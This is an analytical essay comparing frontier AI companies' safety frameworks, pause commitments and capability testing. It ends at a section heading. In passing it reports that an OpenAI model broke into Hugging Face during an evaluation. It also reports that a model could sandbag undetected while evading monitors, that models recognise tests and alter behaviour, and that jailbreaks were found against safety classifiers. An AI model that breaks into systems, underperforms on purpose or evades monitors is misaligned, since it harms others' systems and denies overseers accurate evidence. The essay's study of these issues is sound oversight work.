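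Version 2 makes a halt at the Critical level more likely, but the halt would probably come later. The Beta let OpenAI keep developing a Critical model if protections had already lowered its score to High, so a well-prepared company need never have stopped. Under version 2, development has to stop by default because no standard exists for Critical models. However, the Beta's limit also applied to models that OpenAI only forecast would reach Critical. In one of its worked examples, staff find a better way to prompt models and project that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops training it until protections are ready. Under version 2, such a forecast calls for additional safeguards during development but doesn't trigger the halt.

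These comparisons assume that OpenAI would have followed the Beta, but it is doubtful that it would have followed every part. The Beta promised that independent third parties would audit the test results and protections. Version 2 provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. According to the post, the new wording is "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had ignored the original promise.

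### Where OpenAI can use its own judgement

Several of the duties depend on terms that OpenAI interprets for itself. For example, OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because this judgement is holistic, the Safety Advisory Group can declare a model High despite low scores, or discount high ones.

The standard for safeguards gives OpenAI even more discretion. When it announced version 2, OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The procedure became more demanding, since the company now has to map routes to harm and measure each safeguard, but OpenAI also chooses the level each safeguard has to reach. The post pointed out that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right goal at any level of danger, so the phrase doesn't explain what High specifically requires. Leadership can also accept the remaining risk and release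 a model even if the Safety Advisory Group finds its safeguards insufficient.

OpenAI also decides which systems to examine. The framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. It covers every frontier model planned for release and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its files or letting customers retrain it. This scope is fairly broad, and the post welcomed it. But a new model can rely on an earlier model's report, and OpenAI expects that most deployments will need few new safeguards. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

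The framework covers internal use less fully than public release. Version 2 applies to agents that only employees use if they are "significant" and represent a "substantial" increase in the capability frontier. OpenAI will also test a version of a model during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Both conditions require OpenAI to have a good idea of what a model can do before testing it thoroughly. If the company underestimates a model, as it did with the one that broke into Hugging Face, it may not give that model the closest scrutiny. OpenAI later said that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

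### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI can also lower its requirements because of what another company does. Suppose a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and doesn't protect it as well as OpenAI would. The world is now more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model may prevent little additional harm. Version 2 therefore has a marginal-risk clause. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

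1. OpenAI assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The logic is reasonable for a single decision, because refusing to help attackers achieves less if they can already use a similarly powerful model with no protections. But the third condition compares OpenAI only with the developer that prompted the change. If every company had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were slightly better than those of the least careful company. Together, these small reductions could meaningfully increase risk. The first condition should prevent this, but only if someone assesses their combined effect, and OpenAI's assessment covers only its own adjustment.

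*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supported the clause, although the post expressed scepticism about OpenAI generally and about whether the company would stay more protective than its rivals. It argued that a public promise was better than none, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards had become inadequate.

Rivals can also affect a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to that step, so a rival's release could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient with no public acknowledgement. Neither argument appears in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about Astra, in which the company based its case for release on the strength of its own safeguards.

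### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Version 2 guarantees no risk mitigation, according to the most systematic reading of it as a set of duties, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes it easy, hard or impossible for people to do. It classifies what each passage about leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee does. A passage might allow, encourage, discourage or request an action. The two strongest classes are "demand" and "refuse", which people cannot work around.

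An analysis of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework found that it requests safety measures but demands none. The only action the analysis lists as refused is filibustering, which means the Safety Advisory Group cannot block leadership. The analysis also found that OpenAI gave low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks. Most seriously, it concluded that the chief executive can bypass the tests, reject the recommendations and release a model with dangerous abilities, particularly if a competitor has already released one.

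Part of this result follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework can't demand anything because it is physically just a PDF file. By that standard no voluntary policy could contain a demand, so the method can't be used to distinguish a strict policy from a loose one. Their finding that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities is also weakly supported. They base it on OpenAI's removal of the Medium level, but the Beta version had permitted those releases too, and its Medium level described far less dangerous abilities than High.

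The finding about leadership doesn't depend on these choices, because Appendix B explicitly gives leadership the power to override. The board is still a check, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that it is a strong one, citing its failed attempt to hold the chief executive to account in 2023. The post likewise predicted that OpenAI would do whatever its leadership wanted. Neither document can show how the board would act in a new dispute. Since 2025, new laws have added some duties that don't depend on the board.

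There is also a good case for leaving decisions to judgement, because capability tests are noisy. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of a model. A rule tied to a score would therefore fail to stop some dangerous models. Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training. It built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently and added expert assessments. Astra did well on those too. A rigid rule would have given the right answer in this case, but nobody could have known that from the first score.

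The Beta version of OpenAI's framework set a firm limit based on tests of models with safeguards in place. A model could meet that limit just by refusing requests, so following the rule exactly might have cleared an unsafe model. Even the rule that the Safety Advisory Group cannot filibuster can help safety, because it lets leadership order a pause without waiting for the group.

Noise in test results is a reason to let experts interpret them, but not to let the chief executive release a model after those experts have advised against it. Version 2 doesn't require the board's approval before leadership rejects a warning, though OpenAI could add that requirement and still keep the freedom to stop work at any time. It also doesn't require the safety margin that the post recommended for uncertain tests, which would mean acting when a model's scores come close to the danger level.

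## How other companies' frameworks compare

Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, leave the decision about a dangerous model to people inside the company. The companies differ more in what they promise to stop and when. Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The company originally promised to pause training whenever safety fell behind, but now it must delay only if its competitors are far behind or have strong protections of their own.

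### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched more capable models with stricter protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. The commitment covered training as well as release, and it didn't depend on what anyone else did.

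Anthropic kept the promise through the next three revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still includes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But Anthropic loosened the supporting rules in those revisions. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and extended one of its deadlines for a full assessment from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In version 2.2 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some were good. For example, the three-month schedule had pushed teams to run tests often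 instead of improving them.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A strong argument that a model is safe, at each capability threshold, is now one of the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

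An appendix keeps a duty to delay both development and deployment, but only for models that reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

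Anthropic has no duty to stop when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. It can also continue when it is in doubt, because both duties depend on good evidence about rivals, which it expects to lack in many cases. OpenAI did the opposite with Astra in August 2026, when it treated its own uncertainty as a reason to act.

Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it can pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026), which any company can do without a policy. The new text is stricter than the old one mainly in its reporting requirements. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If the report justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose the same dangers, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit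 Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause has no such requirement.

### Was it a broken promise?

In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In the policy, Anthropic adds that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

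An Anthropic employee defended the rewrite in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company had made a binding promise. A commenter on the essay at the forum LessWrong said Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that the commenter should hold it accountable.

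Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, but they see some value in a company being honest about its constraints.

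The staff member is right about the wording, since Anthropic changed the policy by the procedure it had published. But a promise that a company may withdraw once it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little to rely on. Anthropic also withdrew the promise early. The policy describes a world in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, but according to the policy itself, this situation "has not yet arisen".

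### A threshold met by forecast

Within nine months of rewriting its framework, Anthropic reached the one threshold that can still oblige it to delay. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. If an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, it multiplies effective scale by 9, so a year at twice that pace would multiply it by 81.

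Anthropic's threshold, a twofold speed-up, is much lower than OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects, so it can act before the acceleration shows up in its data. But its threshold triggers a weaker response, because that response depends on what rivals are doing, while OpenAI's halt at Critical applies regardless.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The declaration may have come late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review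 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures, against the 2 required, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then.

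Twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic would use the time to secure the model's files and improve its alignment, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic delayed the model's training, although the headline refers to its release. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the decision, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

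Anthropic stopped before an incident, and it stopped training, which comes before release. The case is weaker evidence for the framework, because neither Nolan nor Ortutay reports that Anthropic invoked the threshold, and the policy would have required the delay only if Anthropic had been clearly ahead or its competitors had all shown strong protections. Anthropic appears to have used the discretion its policy allows.

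### What the other companies promise to stop

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, is built around Critical Capability Levels, which serve the same purpose as OpenAI's thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, no model may be broadly deployed until an internal body has approved a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Broad deployment is therefore blocked by default, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis that welcomed the update overall, called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

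Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI published frameworks in 2025. Meta promised to stop developing a model at its "critical" level and to hold back release at the level below. However, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other tools already posed might not qualify. Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its thresholds without suitable safeguards, but did not promise to halt development. xAI set test results that its models should achieve before deployment. It also planned to temporarily shut down a system already in use if letting it run would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe.

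| Company and date of text | What it undertakes to stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release at High; development at Critical | Until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, also until it has specified them |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Development and deployment | At the automated-research threshold, if it is clearly ahead or all relevant competitors have strong protections |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Broad deployment | Until an internal body approves a safety case |
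| Meta, 2025 | Release at "high"; development at "critical" | Until it has reduced the risk |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Development and deployment | If it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk |
| Amazon, 2025 | Deployment | Until safeguards are suitable |
| xAI, 2025 | Deployment; a system already running | If test results are too poor; if a catastrophe threatens |

On paper, nearly all of these stops come before release, and none requires an incident first. Fewer apply during development, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The wording also goes out of date quickly, as Anthropic alone issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

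### What outside scores measure

Researchers at SaferAI have produced the most detailed scoring of these policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, which builds AI for businesses, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall can't be blamed on the immaturity of the field.

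One practice they look for is a commitment to pause development or deployment until the company can achieve the protections that a threshold calls for. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and often did not make clear who could veto a decision. Amazon's policy partly meets the standard because it holds back deployment while development continues. No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which makes it hard to tell when a pause is overdue.

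These scores measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues say that they checked whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality, and that companies may not do what they have documented. The top of their ranking is also out of date, because Anthropic's 34% is based on a 2025 text that still contained the promise to pause.

Companies can do less than they promise. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These lapses were small, and Anthropic judged the risk minimal, but nobody could have found them by scoring the policy's text. Companies can also exceed their promises, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay.

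METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares documents of the same kind without grading them, so it has the same limits. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic is more useful for judging conduct because the reviewers could compare the company's conclusions with its private data, though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published.

### The argument that stopping alone is pointless

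Anthropic argues for a conditional promise on the grounds that the risk to the public depends on every developer. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the rest carry on, dangerous models still appear, and the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast the industry moves. The company that paused falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence how others behave. Total risk might therefore stay the same or even rise.

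The argument is strongest for misuse, where it follows the same logic as OpenAI's marginal-risk clause. If five companies sell models that could help someone build a biological weapon and one withdraws, an attacker can still use the other four. The argument is much weaker for accidents that a company's own models cause. If each of the five runs some risk that a model will escape its test environment and attack other systems, a company that stops removes one of the five sources of danger, so careless rivals give it no reason to skip protections against such accidents.

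A second difficulty is that a leading company influences how fast its rivals move. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the company can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He thinks this works best when the company is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that a company further back can also set an example, though less powerfully. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, which isn't worthwhile if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, a pause by the leader would slow its rivals somewhat, contrary to what the original argument assumes.

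Nobody has measured either effect, and a pause's cost surely depends on its length. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after it announced its delay, which suggests that a pause need not be commercially ruinous, but one morning's trading is weak evidence about a year-long stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. But he also thinks the field must slow down, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions.

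The argument also defeats itself if every company accepts it, because each can point to the others and none ever stops, although all might prefer that they all did. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors is meant to prevent this by rewarding rivals for showing that their protections are strong, but it fails as soon as one important competitor declines to take part. Amodei proposes legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Such a law would remove the excuse that others are carrying on, provided it applied to all the companies that matter.

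## Whether capability tests give warning early enough

The companies' frameworks and the law Amodei proposes depend on someone noticing that a model has reached a threshold. If the tests show this only after the model has become dangerous, even the strictest duty to stop takes effect too late.

### Automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI's automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, have preset indicative scores. They measure proxies, tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. In biology, for example, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release, and whether it can use tools for tasks such as ordering materials online.

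OpenAI runs automated tests and checks their results with deep dives, such as laboratory studies and expert testing. It divided testing this way because it now releases models more often and can't run a months-long laboratory study before every release.

If a model stays below every indicative score, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend nothing further. Deep dives are therefore better at correcting false alarms than at finding dangers the automated tests missed, though OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate those tests.

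### Getting a model to show what it can do

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could get from the model, so it tests a version that rarely refuses, using the most powerful settings and the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). If OpenAI plans to publish a model's files, it should also retrain the model for the dangerous task, as an attacker could.

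METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how much work it takes to test a new model. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check that the model had a large enough token budget. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

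Even careful elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test system without cheating has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been tested without the right tools or instructions.

### Testing after the risk has begun

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the automated tests only before release, unless the company forecasts a severe risk during development. But a model that can attack computers may be dangerous before then, as soon as someone connects it to tools. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation.

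The tests of Astra came before its release, but some of the risk had already begun because OpenAI was working with the model internally. OpenAI had to pause some of that work in August.

OpenAI now requires a model to pass alignment tests before employees can use it, and then restricts the model's use for a period, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. This could stop a badly behaved model sooner. But alignment tests examine how a model tends to behave, so they don't replace an early test of its capabilities.

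### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. It becomes saturated once models get nearly everything right, because it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is one example, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, lists others. On the rebuilt version of ExploitBench, Astra scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't prove that Astra had seen the old answers. But a better model could still score higher on the new test.

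Test questions can also leak. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) stopped collecting data on one public benchmark early because a few participants had found its questions online. A model trained on web text could have seen them too. Leaks raise scores, so by themselves they cause false alarms rather than late warnings. They delay a warning only if testers suspect a leak and wrongly dismiss a real result.

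Replacing tests that have become too easy is slow and expensive. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November it had harder tasks, on which public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

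### Better tools after the test

Testers can only use the tools that exist at the time. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents built on the same model. OpenAI was therefore offering the model in a substantially different form less than four weeks after its release, though nothing in the system card's summary of dots suggests that they made Astra more dangerous.

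Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers major changes that OpenAI itself makes to a model. For tools that outsiders build, OpenAI promises only to monitor developments and reassess its tests as needed.

There is little direct evidence of how much dangerous ability new tools have added to AI models after the models were tested. The closest comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that AI models alone often did better on biology questions than novices using AI models. The novices evidently left some of the models' ability unused, and better software or more practice might let them use it.

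### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which can distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model might behave well because it expects to be watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an analysis that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

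It is less clear how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The difference could partly reflect which tasks made the model suspect a test, and the study concluded that awareness of testing did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to the test but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

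*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but noted that they may recognise a test without writing this down. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, so the developer had less evidence about the model.

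Most of this evidence concerns behaviour, but the greater danger for capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* stated that current models probably couldn't hide it from basic monitoring. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. These adversarial tests show that Astra can do this, but not that it does so on its own initiative.

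If OpenAI finds that a model can sandbag and tends to, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework suggests either finding a way to elicit the model's full ability or assuming a cautious upper estimate of its true score. Both are sensible, but they help only if testers suspect sandbagging.

### How far below the danger level to set the alarm

Companies can partly make up for late tests by setting the alarm level below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose an ability doubles every d months and the company tests it every t months. A model that scores just below the alarm level at one test could improve by a factor of 2^(t/d) before the next, so the company has to set the alarm level at the dangerous level divided by 2^(t/d).

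Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that METR's time horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. If tests were three months apart, for example, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.78, between tests, so the alarm would have to be set about 44% below the danger level. If the danger level were 40-hour tasks, the alarm would have to go off at about 22 hours.

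METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a longer-run doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.35 in three months, so the alarm threshold can be set about 26% below the danger level. The table shows how much the interval between tests affects this margin.

| Time between tests | Margin needed if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Margin needed if it doubles every 7 months |
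|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 9% |
| 3 months | 44% | 26% |
| 6 months | 69% | 45% |

These margins only ensure that the warning comes by the time the model reaches the danger level, but the company also needs time to respond. If safeguards take a month to build and the model keeps improving during that month, the three-month margin rises from 44% to about 54% at the faster rate. Pausing training would remove the need for the extra margin.

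Task length is only an illustration. OpenAI doesn't use it to define High or Critical capability, and the ability to design a pathogen or attack a bank may grow at a quite different rate. Ability can also jump when a company trains a new model, and a smooth curve would then understate the margin needed.

The measurements are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put the 44% margin between 41% and 47%. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than the growth expected in three months. A company that sets its danger level in hours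 of human work should therefore worry more about measuring those hours correctly than about the exact growth rate.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such measurements greatly exaggerate what models do in practice. Naam compared estimates based on METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than METR's self-contained tasks. If dangerous projects are equally messy, benchmarks would trigger a warning before models could carry out those projects in practice.

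### Do high scores mean real danger?

Uplift trials test this more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without AI. The best recent examples are in biology.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Some novices could use several leading AI models from 2025, and others had only the internet. Novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets where the two groups could be compared, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

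*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

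Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. AI may have helped participants grow cells, which 68.8% did with AI and 55.3% did without it, and those with AI generally got further through each task. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

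The laboratory result is much less alarming than the screen-based one, but it doesn't rule out that AI helps. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Many participants also used AI poorly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory work depends on skills that are easier to show than to describe.

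Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it, far more than actually did. OpenAI also uses expert opinion to choose some of its indicative scores in biology, so those scores could share this error. An error in this direction would make OpenAI cautious too early, which is safer than too late.

The laboratory trial is also too slow to give early warning. Hong and colleagues published it six months after it ended. In that time, METR's measure would grow about 1.8-fold even at the slower doubling rate, and the models in the trial are now well over a year old. Trials like this are more useful for checking whether automated tests measure the right thing.

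Cybersecurity tests can get closer to real danger because a test can involve the same act as an attack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular says it planted no flaws in the real systems it used to test Astra. The results still depended on the type of test. Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges in a simpler set but left most of the medium and hard challenges on real systems unsolved.

### "Reached" and "cannot rule out"

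Tests can overstate or understate a model's capabilities, so a company has to decide what to do when it is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. If it waits until it is sure, it continues without added protections in the meantime. If it acts whenever it can't rule the threshold out, it adds protections sooner but may later find that it didn't need them.

OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical to a firm finding that it was. If it had waited for the firm finding, it would have had 25 fewer days to prepare. But acting early meant delaying parts of Astra's development, and OpenAI warned users that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. If a false alarm keeps defenders from using a good tool, software flaws may go unfixed for longer.

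The early standard usually makes sense for severe harm because missing a dangerous model would be much more harmful than a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the model is past the threshold. The company should act when p times the harm from a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the company should act once p exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Waiting until the model has more likely than not crossed the threshold would be right only if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

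The early standard works best when a company has tests that a safe model would fail. If every benchmark is saturated, testers can't rule out danger in any new model, and the company must either treat all new models as dangerous or return to relying on judgement. Astra failed all of Irregular's hardest challenges, so those tests can still provide some evidence of limits to its abilities.

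## Models that reached High and were released with safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on the "cannot rule out" standard. Between May 2025 and July 2026, they released several models that might have crossed a threshold, and gave each one the safeguards required above that threshold. They decided on the safeguards before release and did not cite an incident as the reason for any of them. Because they released every model in this group, it is hard to tell how much the rules restrained the companies.

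### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became Anthropic's first model with ASL-3 protections. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, was far enough below this threshold to need only ASL-2 protections, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. After its launch, Anthropic therefore decided to apply ASL-3 protections to the next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for this decision. The company wanted the protections ready before they might be required, and it expected to have to improve them.

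Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic still hadn't determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, and said it might remove them if the model turned out not to need them.

The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's files. One limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the files are so large, this makes stealing them slow and easier to notice.

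Before launch, Anthropic paid outside researchers to attack the classifiers while they were running on Sonnet 3.7. This and other testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it found ways to fix. It didn't announce any delay to the release.

Anthropic had loosened its rules shortly before this, and a forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused it of changing an earlier commitment. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept that commitment, because it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached the threshold. A weakness of provisional ratings is that, although they bring safeguards forward, a company can argue that its other duties at the threshold haven't started yet.

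### A month's notice in biology

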